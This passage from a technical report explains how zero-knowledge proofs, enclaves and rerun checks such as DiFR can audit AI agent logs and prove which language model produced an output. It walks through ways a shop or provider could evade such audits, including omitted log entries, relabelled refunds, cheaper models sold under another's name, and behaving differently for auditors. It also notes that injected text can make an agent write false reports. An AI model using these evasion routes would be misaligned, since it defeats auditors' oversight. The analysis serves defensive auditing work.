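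Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also makes diversion attacks on attested TLS harmless, because a diverted connection can end only at another machine belonging to the same trusted organisation. He treats all enclaves with the approved measurement as equally trustworthy. This is true for secrecy but not for logs, because two copies of the log program can run in the same guarded data centre with valid certificates but different logs.

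An auditor who doesn't want to rely on a single host could ask the shop to run the log program at two providers and have both copies sign every entry. The shop would then need keys from approved machines at both providers to forge e4. According to the forum post, integrity generally improves when independent operators run the same work, since one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy. But each added copy weakens secrecy, because each provider's machines hold the customers' messages and a successful attack on either would expose them.

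## Proving a statement about a log without showing the log

A shop that extracts the attestation key from its own server can forge any attestation report. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a secret inside a processor, so it can convince an auditor even if the shop owns the machine and controls all the software on it. It also lets the shop prove, for example, that every refund in the log stayed within 200 euros without revealing its customers' names, messages or purchases.

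### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the shop is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. The method must have three properties:

- If the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts the proof.
- If the statement is false, a cheating prover cannot get it accepted, except with negligible probability. This property is called soundness.
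- The verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Every such proof separates a public statement, x, from a private witness, w. Only the prover knows w, the data that makes x true. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), for example, x is the claim that an agent has permission for a particular request, and w contains the private details that satisfy the policy.

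Claus Schnorr's identification protocol is simple enough to do by hand. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) works through it with small numbers. The prover knows a secret number s = 7. Everyone knows y = 13, the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23. The prover wants to show that it knows s without revealing it.

1. The prover picks a random number k = 3 and sends a = 2^3 = 8.
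2. The verifier sends a random challenge c = 5.
3. The prover sends z = k + c × s = 38. Powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps when divided by 23, so this shortens to z = 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2^z and a × y^c leave the same remainder. Both leave 9, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who could answer two different challenges for the same a could calculate s from the two answers, so they effectively know s. Someone who doesn't know s can prepare for only one challenge. They could guess that c will be 5, choose z = 5, and work backwards to a = 8. This succeeds only if the verifier sends 5, a 1 in 11 chance. Real systems have so many possible challenges that a guess has almost no chance of being right.

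The same trick shows why the verifier learns nothing about s. Anyone can write down the conversation 8, 5, 5 without knowing s, by choosing the challenge first. A real conversation looks exactly the same, so it can't reveal s. With numbers this small, the verifier could find s by trying all the possibilities, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody can.

### Removing the live exchange

A live exchange is awkward for an audit because it convinces only the person who chose the challenge. The auditor couldn't use a transcript of it to convince the tax office, since the two sides could have invented the conversation together.

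The Fiat-Shamir method replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash:

`c = H(x || a)`

The prover has to fix *a* before computing *c*, and can't predict the hash. The result is a single message that anyone can check at any time. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) note in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that the security argument usually treats the hash function as perfectly random, which is an idealisation.

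The hash has to cover the whole statement. If it left out y in Schnorr's protocol, a dishonest prover could choose a, compute c, pick any z, and then solve for a y that makes the proof valid, without knowing the secret for that y. In a proof about a log, the hash therefore has to include the commitment to the log and the limit of 200 euros. It should also include a nonce if the auditor wants to know that the shop made the proof in response to a particular request.

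### From a rule to equations and a short proof

Schnorr's protocol proves only that someone knows a particular kind of secret. To prove that a program ran correctly, the prover first turns the program into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. The circuit works with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so results wrap around to 0 when they reach p.

Suppose the circuit has to check that a refund of v cents is no more than 20,000. It has no built-in "less than", so the prover writes v in binary and supplies the bits `b_0` to `b_31`, which must satisfy

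`v = b_0 + 2 b_1 + 4 b_2 + ... + 2^31 b_31`

`b_i × (b_i - 1) = 0` for every bit

The second equation holds only if each bit is 0 or 1, so v must lie between 0 and 2^32 - 1. The prover does the same for d = 20,000 - v. For the coat, v is 18,000 and d is 2,000, and both fit into 32 bits. For the 950-euro refund, d would be -75,000, which wraps around to p - 75,000. In many proof systems p has about 77 digits, so no choice of 32 bits adds up to that number, and the prover cannot satisfy the equations.

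A realistic program may produce millions of intermediate values. Sending them all to the verifier would reveal the data, and checking them would take a long time. Instead, the prover encodes them in polynomials so that the equations hold everywhere only if two polynomials are identical. The prover commits to the polynomials, and the verifier compares their values at a few random points.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can have the same value at no more than a million points. If the verifier picks at random from 2^250 points, the chance of picking one where they agree is less than 1 in 2^230. The points come from the Fiat-Shamir hash, which is computed after the prover has made the commitment, so the prover can't tailor the polynomials to them.

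Proofs of this kind are short, but they are zero-knowledge only if the prover adds random values that mask the data. Allen and colleagues warn that the blockchain industry often says "ZK" when it means only that a proof is short. A shop that relies on a proof to protect its customers should therefore check that its software adds these random values.

### Proving the run of an ordinary program

Designing a circuit by hand for each rule is slow and easy to get wrong. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) describe how zkVMs work in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*.

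The shop could write its refund check in a normal programming language and compile it for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The zkVM runs the program and records every intermediate state in a table, with one row per instruction. The rows must satisfy a fixed set of equations. For an addition, the result must equal the sum of the two inputs modulo 2^32, as on a 32-bit processor. The zkVM then makes a short proof that the table satisfies all the equations. According to Wen and colleagues, a verifier can check such a proof in milliseconds even if the program ran for hours.

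A production zkVM has hundreds of thousands of these equations, and a missing one can let a false proof through.

*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) explains that the verifier checks the proof against the public inputs, the outputs and an identifier of the compiled program. The verifier never runs the program. As with an enclave's measurement, someone still has to review the source code and confirm that it compiles to the program with this identifier.

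Researchers have already applied zkVMs to company records. An, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the zkVM RISC Zero to prove results computed from network traffic logs without revealing the logs. They wanted to avoid TEEs, which they describe as complex to deploy and hard to scale. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) uses the same zkVM for business processes whose details companies want to keep from each other.

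### The refund limit with the amounts hidden

Suppose the shop wants to prove that every refund in its five-entry log is at most 200 euros. It first publishes a commitment to the log and then proves that the committed entries meet this limit. *VeriRouter* (2026) calls this common pattern "commit-and-prove". The hash chain already provides the commitment, `h_5`.

| Part of the proof | What it contains |
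|---|---|
| Public statement x | The starting value `h_0`, the last value `h_5`, the number of entries (5) and the limit (20,000 cents) |
| Private witness w | The five entries e1 to e5, including a random value in each |

The program accepts only if both of these conditions hold:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)` for i = 1 to 5

`0 ≤ amount(e_i) ≤ 20,000` for every entry `e_i` of type "refund"

The random values stop anyone from guessing an entry from the registered chain values.

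The program starts from `h_0` and hashes the entries in order to get `h_5`. It also finds one refund, e4, and confirms that 18,000 is within the limit. The auditor should take `h_5` from the transparency log rather than from the shop, because the shop could supply the commitment to a different log.

A valid proof shows the auditor that the log has five entries and contains no refund over 200 euros, without revealing how many of the entries are refunds, what the amounts were or who received the money.

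The shop never logged the 950-euro refund, so the log still ends in `h_5`, the program checks the same five entries, and the proof passes. This does not violate soundness, because the statement covers only the entries behind `h_5` and is true of them. If the shop had logged the refund as a sixth entry, it could not have made this proof for `h_6`.

The proof may even make the omission harder to notice. An auditor who read the whole log might find a message in which a customer mentions the 950 euros, or see that an order has a return but no refund. The proof hides these clues. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) says that testing whether a log is complete requires a record that the agent does not write. For the shop, that would be the payment provider's statement.

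The auditor also has to examine the wording of the rule. The program checks entries of type "refund", so it would ignore 950 euros logged as a "goodwill credit". Five refunds of 190 euros to the same customer would also pass. The shop's policy allows larger refunds if a person approves them, so a more useful program would accept a refund above the limit when the log contains a matching approval.

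### When a signature or a Merkle proof is enough

Many audits don't need a zero-knowledge proof. If the auditor trusts an accountant who has read the whole log, the accountant can sign the statement "no refund in the log behind `h_5` exceeds 200 euros". This signature takes little computation to make and is easy to understand. A signature from the shop would only show that the shop makes this claim.

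A Merkle proof is enough when the reader is allowed to see the entry. If the customer with the torn coat disputes the amount, the shop can reveal e4 and prove with a few hundred bytes that it belongs to the registered log. A tax office could ask for 50 entries of its choice and check them the same way. But a Merkle proof for e4 doesn't cover the other entries, so the shop can't use Merkle proofs to show that all refunds stayed within the limit without revealing every one of them.

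The shop can also reveal only some fields of each entry. The log program hashes each field separately with a random value, then hashes the results into the entry. The shop can later show the auditor each entry's type and amount, and give only hashes for the names and messages. The auditor checks the limit by reading the amounts. SD-JWT, a format for signed data, works this way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests using SD-JWT or the BBS+ signature scheme to show that a legitimate person authorised an action without revealing who.

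For a small shop, this selective disclosure is probably the better choice. It needs only hashes, and the auditor sees real amounts instead of relying on complicated proof software. But the auditor has to receive something for every entry, and the amounts can be sensitive. A competitor could learn a lot from a list of all refunds, and an exact amount and time may identify a customer. In those cases, a zero-knowledge proof is worth the added complexity.

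*Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026), which covers searches for nearby people or things on encrypted location data, combines all three methods in one audit record. The server's signature shows that it issued a receipt for the search, a Merkle proof shows that a particular item was among the results, and a zero-knowledge proof of about 724 bytes covers the hidden locations. The record must contain the whole zero-knowledge proof because an auditor could not recheck it from its hash alone.

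### Agents that exchange proofs instead of data

Gopalakrishna's study, from August 2026, applies zero-knowledge proofs to agents that need to verify something about each other's data. In its example, a trading agent is trying to place a client's order. A risk agent must confirm that the order is no larger than 10 million dollars, but doesn't need the exact amount. At present, the trading agent would either send the amount or write that it had checked. The risk agent can't rely on such a message, because malicious text in the trading agent's input could have caused it to write a false one.

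A gateway, a small program without a language model, sits between the two agents. A governance team writes the permitted rules and signs them, so an agent can't register a looser rule for itself. When the risk agent asks for a check, the gateway issues a fresh nonce. Proof software next to the private data then commits to the amount and generates the proof. The gateway verifies the proof and adds the result to a hash-chained audit log that never contains the amount.

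The commitment is of a type named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen:

`C = v × G + r × K`

Here v is the amount, r is a random number, and G and K are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. C reveals nothing about v. Commitments can be added and subtracted, so the gateway can calculate a commitment to "limit minus v" from C and the public limit. The prover then uses Bulletproofs, a compact type of range proof, to show that both v and the difference lie between 0 and 2^32 - 1, as in the refund circuit.

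Each proof's Fiat-Shamir hash covers the rule and its version, the nonce, the order's reference and the identities of both agents, so a proof made for one order fails verification for any other.

Gopalakrishna ran eleven experiments, including an honest one as a baseline. The software rejected proofs with a changed bit, proofs replayed with another nonce or rule version, and rules without a valid governance signature. It also detected an edited entry in the audit log. None of 2,000 random forgeries of one part of the proof succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security because the mathematics makes success astronomically unlikely, and Gopalakrishna calls it a sanity check. Another 19 checks tested the system over two common protocols, the Model Context Protocol, which agents use to call tools, and Agent2Agent, which they use to talk to each other. For example, an order with no proof attached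 did not go through.

The study reports that a 32-bit limit check on a single virtual processor takes 6.2 milliseconds to prove and 1.0 millisecond to verify, with a proof of 608 bytes. These figures appear to cover one range proof, but a limit check needs two. By the study's formula, a combined proof for both ranges takes 672 bytes, and making it probably takes about 12 milliseconds, which is still fast enough to run before every refund. A simpler method that Gopalakrishna built for comparison took about three quarters of a second for each step and produced a 28-kilobyte proof.

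A single proof covering 16 range statements of 64 bits each is 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 for separate proofs, and takes about half as long to verify. Generating it takes 173 milliseconds, so the shop would be better off doing this once a day than during each conversation.

Gopalakrishna says that anyone can re-verify an accepted claim later, but the audit log stores only the commitment and a hash of the proof. A hash is not enough to re-verify a claim, as is acknowledged in the location-search design. The shop would also have to keep the proofs, which would take little space at under a kilobyte each.

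The refund log could use the same commitments, with the log program writing C into each refund entry in place of the amount. The shop could then prove that refunds stayed within the limit without running hashes through a circuit. The auditor could also add up all the commitments and ask the shop to reveal only the total. If the shop's total was 180 euros and the payment provider's was 1,130, the auditor would see that 950 euros were missing from the log.

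### A valid proof about the wrong number

Gopalakrishna considers the source of the data a more serious limitation than the computation needed to produce proofs. A range proof shows that the committed value is within the limit, but not that it matches the value in the company's order system. The trading agent could commit to 7.35 million dollars when the real order was for 12.5 million, and the proof would still be valid. Likewise, e4 in the refund log could contain 180 euros when the payment provider had sent more.

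One remedy is to run the proof software next to the order system and have that system sign the commitment, so the agent never handles the amount. Another is to add hardware attestation, so the verifier knows which program read the value. Gopalakrishna ties the attestation report and the proof to each other. The report contains a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and the order's reference, and the proof's Fiat-Shamir hash covers the report, so nobody can combine a genuine report with someone else's proof.

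So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a simulated attestation authority whose secret key anyone can derive, so the tests show that the protocol works but not whether it would be secure on real hardware. The auditor would also have to trust the attestation key again. If the shop had extracted that key, the proof about the committed value would remain sound, but the attestation would no longer show where the value came from. Even genuine attestation identifies only the program that read the value, so the program would still need a secure connection to the order system, one that the machine's host couldn't redirect.

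*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) describes a system closer to an ordinary audit. The agents exchange full messages as usual and make the proofs afterwards. According to Gopalakrishna, an outside audit service then checks claims about the messages' format, number and type, and the tokens used, without seeing the text. This could settle a billing dispute. The system keeps the messages private from the auditor but not from the other agent, which has already received them.

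### ZKMLOps and the audit of a credit model

Scaramuzza and colleagues designed ZKMLOps, a framework for using zero-knowledge proofs in compliance work on machine-learning systems. It helps a company choose a proof method and organises each audit into four steps: setup, key exchange, proof and verification. A company can replace the proof software without redesigning the audit.

For example, a bank might calculate credit scores with a secret model, and an auditing company might want to know that the bank uses the model it declared. The auditor sends an input, the bank runs the model and proves that the score is correct without revealing the model's parameters, and the auditor checks the proof with a verification key.

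The researchers measured several proof tools on small neural networks, averaging ten runs on an eight-core server. The table shows the results for the simplest network and for LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits with roughly 60,000 parameters.

| Network and tool | Making the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest network, ezkl | 0.49 s | 10 ms | 24 KB |
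| Simplest network, snarkjs | 0.75 s | 555 ms | 0.8 KB |
| Simplest network, STARK | 315 s | 12 ms | 280 KB |
| LeNet-5, ezkl | 66 s | 101 ms | 767 KB |
| LeNet-5, snarkjs | 19 s | 611 ms | 0.8 KB |
| LeNet-5, GKR | 0.33 s | 91 ms | 46 KB |

No tool was best at everything. The STARK tool took over 43 minutes to prove one run of a small image network, although checking the proof took only 12 milliseconds. Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between tools may partly reflect how mature the software is. Another version of *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* reports that the framework's overhead is stable and becomes negligible as the circuits grow. The measurements show that such audits are feasible for small models when the result isn't needed immediately. A large language model has billions of parameters, and proving its output takes far more computation.

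In the credit example, the bank generates the verification key and sends it to the auditor, so the auditor needs another source to confirm that the key belongs to the approved model. Better software wouldn't close this gap, so whoever approves the model should record its key, or a commitment to it, at that time. The proof also covers only the input the auditor sent, so the bank could use the approved model for the auditor and another for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues begin their paper with a similar case, Volkswagen, whose cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. To rule out a switch of models, the bank would have to commit to its real decisions as it makes them and let the auditor choose which ones it must prove.

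### Personal data and trade secrets

An audit record may contain health data, legal advice or details about people who never dealt with the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that showing such a record to an auditor creates a new privacy risk and may break the rules the audit is supposed to enforce. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a given purpose. Gopalakrishna argues that an auditor whose purpose is to check a limit needs only a yes or no. A 2024 EU regulation on digital identity wallets similarly names zero-knowledge proofs as a way to confirm a fact about someone without revealing the data behind it.

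The proofs could also ease the conflict between deleting data and keeping logs. The shop could prove that its refunds for March obeyed the limit, keep the proof and the commitments, and delete the amounts and messages. With Pedersen commitments, nobody could recover a deleted amount from C once the shop had also deleted the random number r.

But the shop has to make the proof before it deletes anything, because making the proof requires the witness. If the auditor asks a year later, after the log has been deleted, whether refunds to one postcode took longer than others, the shop can't prove an answer. The auditor therefore has to choose the questions in advance. This hampers investigations, where the important question often emerges only after someone has read the record.

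Even with a proof, the gateway and anyone watching the network can still see which rule an agent checked, when and how often. A burst of checks against a trading limit, for example, reveals that somebody is trading. The method works only for rules that a program can decide exactly. The shop can prove that a refund was under 200 euros, but not that the agent's reply was fair or polite.

If the shop's fraud checks are trade secrets, it could put them in the witness, publish a commitment to them, and prove that every refund passed the committed checks. Computer Architecture Today's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a similar use in cloud computing, where a provider could convince a client that it ran a service faithfully without revealing how the service works. From the shop's proof, the auditor would know that the same checks were applied to every refund in the log, but not whether the checks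 were any good. To establish that, someone the auditor trusts would have to read the checks once, under a confidentiality agreement, and sign the commitment.

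## Proving that a named model produced the output

The shop's refund limit is a short program with an exact rule, so it is fairly easy to prove. But a language model decided to refund the torn coat, and the auditor may want evidence of which one. A company could advertise a large, carefully tested model and answer with a cheaper one.

Only the company that runs the model (the provider) can make such a proof, because the prover needs the model's weights. If the shop uses a model through another company's API, that company has to produce the proof.

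Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out the claim precisely. The public statement has four parts:

- the architecture A, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers
- the input x
- the output y
- a commitment C to the weights

The verifier accepts if some set of weights matches C and makes architecture A turn x into y. The weights are the private witness.

In the coat refund example, x would contain the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the price of 180 euros, and y would be the tool call that orders the refund. If the log program records x and y, or hashes of them, the auditor can match the proof to the log.

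The statement also needs a seed. A model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the provider's software usually picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A provider that chose the seed could try different ones until it got the answer it wanted. The proof system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore derives the seed from a nonce that the client supplies.

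### Why transformers are expensive to prove

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token draw on earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Most of this work is multiplying by weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) puts one pass through GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, at over 100 million multiplications. A single circuit for that pass would have over a billion constraints, and current models are hundreds of times larger.

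The many multiplications take comparatively little computation to prove. Each number in a matrix product is a long sum, and the sumcheck protocol can prove a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge and the number of remaining terms halves, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Only the prover has to work through all the terms.

Other operations do not reduce to additions and multiplications so easily. Softmax turns a token's attention scores `z_1` to `z_n` into shares that add up to 1:

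`share_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_n))`

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a layer at a similar scale by dividing them by a square root. Circuits have no operations for exponentials or square roots, so provers look up the values in tables. NanoZK's table for each such function lists 65,536 input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. For a division a / b = c, the prover shows that a = b × c.

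Softmax takes especially long to prove because attention compares tokens with one another. For 512 tokens, one attention unit produces a grid of 262,144 scores, and a model has many of these units in every layer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves how well a trained model performs on texts chosen by an auditor. With models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens, softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time. The multiplications by weights took only 4 to 6 seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give the total proving time as 41 to 59 seconds.

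Chips run models in floating point, which rounds after every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Proofs use whole numbers modulo a prime. The provider therefore has to convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole numbers (1.25 might become 125). It must also show that no value wraps around at the prime, because if one did, a wrong calculation could satisfy the equations. Sable uses a prime close to 2^31, and a single sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2^29.

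This conversion changes the model. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's whole-number version and the ordinary model had the same most likely token at only 86.3 percent of positions. The loss of quality can be small. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg reports scores within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. But the two versions will often word an answer differently, so a provider that proves the converted model must also serve that version to its customers.

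Proving also takes a lot of memory and computation beyond what running the model needs. Many provers calculate with numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, Sable commits to about 600 billion values and looks up 700 billion, far too many to hold in memory at once.

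### From zkLLM to zkAgent

Early systems proved the outputs of image-recognition networks. One took 88 seconds for a network with 15 million parameters, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). In 2024, zkLLM became the first to handle a language model with 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported proving GPT-2 outputs 185 and 279 times faster than two earlier systems. NanoZK and zkAgent followed in 2026.

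| System | What it proved | Hardware | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B, 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s | Near zero, in a test with a 7B model |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, about 32 tokens | CPU server | 21.8 s | 4,361 s for a transcript of 512 tokens |
| NanoZK | One layer of width 128 | One CPU | 94 s | 1.7 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | CPU server | About 205 s | 0.42 s |

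Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the systems differ in hardware, security level, precision and input length. The table still shows that only zkLLM had been used on a model of useful size. A zkLLM proof is under 200 kilobytes and a zkGPT proof is about 101 kilobytes, so a shop could easily store one with each log entry.

The public version of zkLLM is interactive, so it convinces only the verifier who sends the challenges. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), who built a competing system, describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to certain components. Incomplete coverage matters to an auditor because a proof that covers only the transformer layers doesn't show that the provider chose its answer from the resulting scores.

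NanoZK divides the work by layer. The provider commits to the numbers `h_i` that leave layer i with a value `B_i`, of the same kind as the Pedersen commitments to refund amounts, and links these values in a hash chain:

`c_i = H(c_(i-1) || B_i || i)`

Each layer's proof shows that the layer turned the numbers behind `B_(i-1)` into those behind `B_i`. The provider can make these proofs in parallel, and the proofs for GPT-2's twelve layers would total about 83 kilobytes. An auditor short of time could check only some layers, but a provider could then cheat in the unchecked ones. The auditor should at least choose the layers after the provider has committed to all of them.

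Wang's results for GPT-2 are projections. GPT-2's layers have a width of 768 (the count of numbers representing each token), while the largest complete layer in the experiments had a width of 128. At a width of 256, the combined circuit needed more than the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. Wang projects that proving each GPT-2 layer would take 68 seconds on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all twelve layers one after another.

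That projection looks optimistic. The attention part took 184 seconds on a CPU at width 256. Wang assumes that the time grows with the square of the width and that a GPU is 15 to 30 times faster. On those assumptions, the attention part at width 768 would take about 1,660 seconds on a CPU and 55 to 110 seconds on a GPU, but the projection allows only 25 seconds.

### One pass over a whole transcript

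A model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A provider that made a separate proof for every token would repeat most of the work, because the proof for token 512 would cover the previous 511 tokens again.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the causal mask, a standard feature of language models that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Later text therefore cannot change the numbers calculated for a token. If the provider feeds a finished transcript through the model in one pass, every position gets the same scores as when the model first wrote the text.

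The provider can run the agent normally and afterwards prove a single pass of the model over the transcript. For each token the model wrote, the proof has to show that the scores at the previous position lead to that token. The model didn't write the tool results, so they need other evidence. zkAgent adds either a zkVM proof that a program produced the result or a zkTLS proof that it came from a named web server.

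In the refund log, one pass could cover the customer's message, the order lookup, the returned price, the refund call and the reply. The rounding scheme must not depend on the input, because otherwise a large number late in the transcript could change how the software rounded earlier numbers. zkAgent therefore sets its rounding from the weights alone.

Wang and colleagues report 0.40 seconds per token for a 512-token transcript on GPT-2, which is 767 times faster than zkGPT. By that ratio, zkGPT would take almost 44 hours for the same transcript. Xia and colleagues report that a later version of zkAgent takes about 0.30 seconds per token.

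The team also proved a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds. They conclude that verifiable agent execution is now practical, but the paper's abstract doesn't include the model's name or the number of tokens. At GPT-2's 0.40 seconds per token, 99.74 seconds would cover about 250 tokens, which is very short for programming work. Without the model's name, the result is weak evidence about the much larger models that coding agents normally use.

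### The proving time for a 2,000-token answer

At zkAgent's published rate for GPT-2, proving 2,000 tokens would take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. This figure only gives a sense of scale, because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens at once.

Far longer times appear in the literature. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. The estimate starts from zkLLM's times for Llama 2 13B, which are 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass:

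`986 s × 2,000 = 22.8 days`

`803 s × 2,000 = 18.6 days`

The first calculation counts the time to compute the commitment 2,000 times. The commitment depends only on the weights, so the provider can compute it once and reuse it for every later answer, as Xia and colleagues point out. The total should therefore be about 16 minutes per model instead of 23 days. The second calculation is fair only if the provider makes a separate full-length proof for every token. Proving a single pass over the finished text would take about 13 minutes, plus the time to prove how the provider chose each token from the scores.

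Newer systems are much faster still. The table applies each published rate to 2,000 tokens and assumes that proving time is proportional to length.

| System | Model | Time for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 11 minutes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 23 minutes |
| zkLLM, one pass | Llama 2, 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 45 seconds |
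| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 38 seconds |

Short replies take longer per token to prove than DeepProve's advertised rate of 174 tokens per minute implies. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve's software took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest GPT-2. Going from 4 tokens to 32 raised the time only about 1.8-fold, so a large part of the time is fixed regardless of length. A two-sentence reply like e5 would therefore be proved at far below the advertised rate.

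Sable runs on one GPU, and Solberg estimates the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, but proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. It isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of these proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore currently suits open-weight models and auditors who can store large files.

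Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, one GPU proves about 111 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion for each token. By default, a proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the token that follows. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but uses a looser test than whether the model would have ranked that token first. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

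FlashProve's developers had a computer program check their mathematical arguments for soundness, but they did not do the same for the software that makes and verifies proofs, which they only tested. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which adapts the approach to commercial APIs, lists 696 machine-checked definitions and theorems. A mistake in the verifying software could still let a false proof through.

Attestable's figure comes from the company's own blog. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls the results alpha, doesn't name its proof system and has published nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test. Relying on the figure would be unwise until someone has repeated the test.

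A provider also doesn't have to prove every answer. It can reply immediately, keep the input, output and seed, and generate the proof only if an auditor later selects that answer. Gong and colleagues describe this as a normal way to use non-interactive proofs. If an auditor picks 20 of the shop's refunds each month, even 13 minutes per proof is acceptable.

### Correctly computed and still wrong

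A valid proof shows that the model produced the answer, but not that the answer is true. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a manager has approved a refund of 950 euros, and the model orders the payment as a result. The provider can still prove that every multiplication behind that order was done correctly. The proof would also be valid if the model made up a returns policy or misread the price.

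The proof also doesn't show whose model produced the output. The commitment C fixes some set of weights, but if the weights are secret, a provider could commit to a cheap model from the start and sell it under the name of a better one. Every proof would pass, because each answer came from the committed weights.

If the model's weights are open, the auditor can repeat their conversion to whole numbers and compute the commitment, C. Sable allows this because its commitment is an ordinary Merkle root. If the weights are secret, someone the auditor trusts has to link C to the model's name. An outside evaluator could do this by requiring a proof under C for every test answer. Schnabl and colleagues' attestable audits use enclaves for the same purpose.

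Gong and colleagues add that a valid proof doesn't show how much computation the provider actually did to produce an answer.

### Re-running a sample of answers

Another method, which takes less computation, is to rerun the model for a sample of the provider's answers. Comparing the texts directly doesn't work, because reruns of the same model often differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one prompt was run 1,000 times on the same software, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. The number of other requests a server is handling can change the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. Occasionally that changes which token is chosen, and the rest of the text changes with it.

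Token-DiFR keeps the rerun from diverging from the original. The checker runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass and computes, at each position, which token the model would have chosen after the provider's text so far. Processing a finished text this way is often three to five times faster than generating it.

The checker uses the same seed as the provider, so both add the same random noise to the model's scores. At each position, the model should choose the token i with the highest total

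`total_i = score_i + T × noise_i`

where T is the temperature, a setting for how random the output should be. Suppose T is 1 and the checker gets a total of 3.2 for "refund" and 3.1 for "decline". The model should have written "refund". If the provider's answer has "decline", that position gets a divergence of 0.1, which a difference in rounding could explain. If the answer has a word with a total of 0.4, the divergence is 2.8, and rounding is no longer a plausible explanation.

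More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. The checker caps very large divergences, averages the divergences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold by measuring honest runs on every kind of hardware the provider may use.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method detects a provider that secretly stores its weights at 4-bit precision to save money. Given 300 tokens of output, it separated honest from compressed models almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). An AUC of 1 means every cheating batch scores higher than every honest one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also tested a wrong seed, a slightly wrong temperature and a compressed memory for earlier tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method reliably detected all of these within a few thousand tokens, with false alarms limited to 1 percent of honest batches.

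The method worked less well with Qwen3-30B-A3B when honest providers could use two types of GPU. Differences between the GPUs raised the threshold, and a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to distinguish from normal variation. An auditor can avoid some of this problem by requiring the provider to record which hardware it used.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The provider sends compressed samples of the model's activations along with its answer, and the checker compares them with samples from its own run of the model. But a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send genuine samples that would pass. Only the version with a shared seed tests whether the model would have produced that text.

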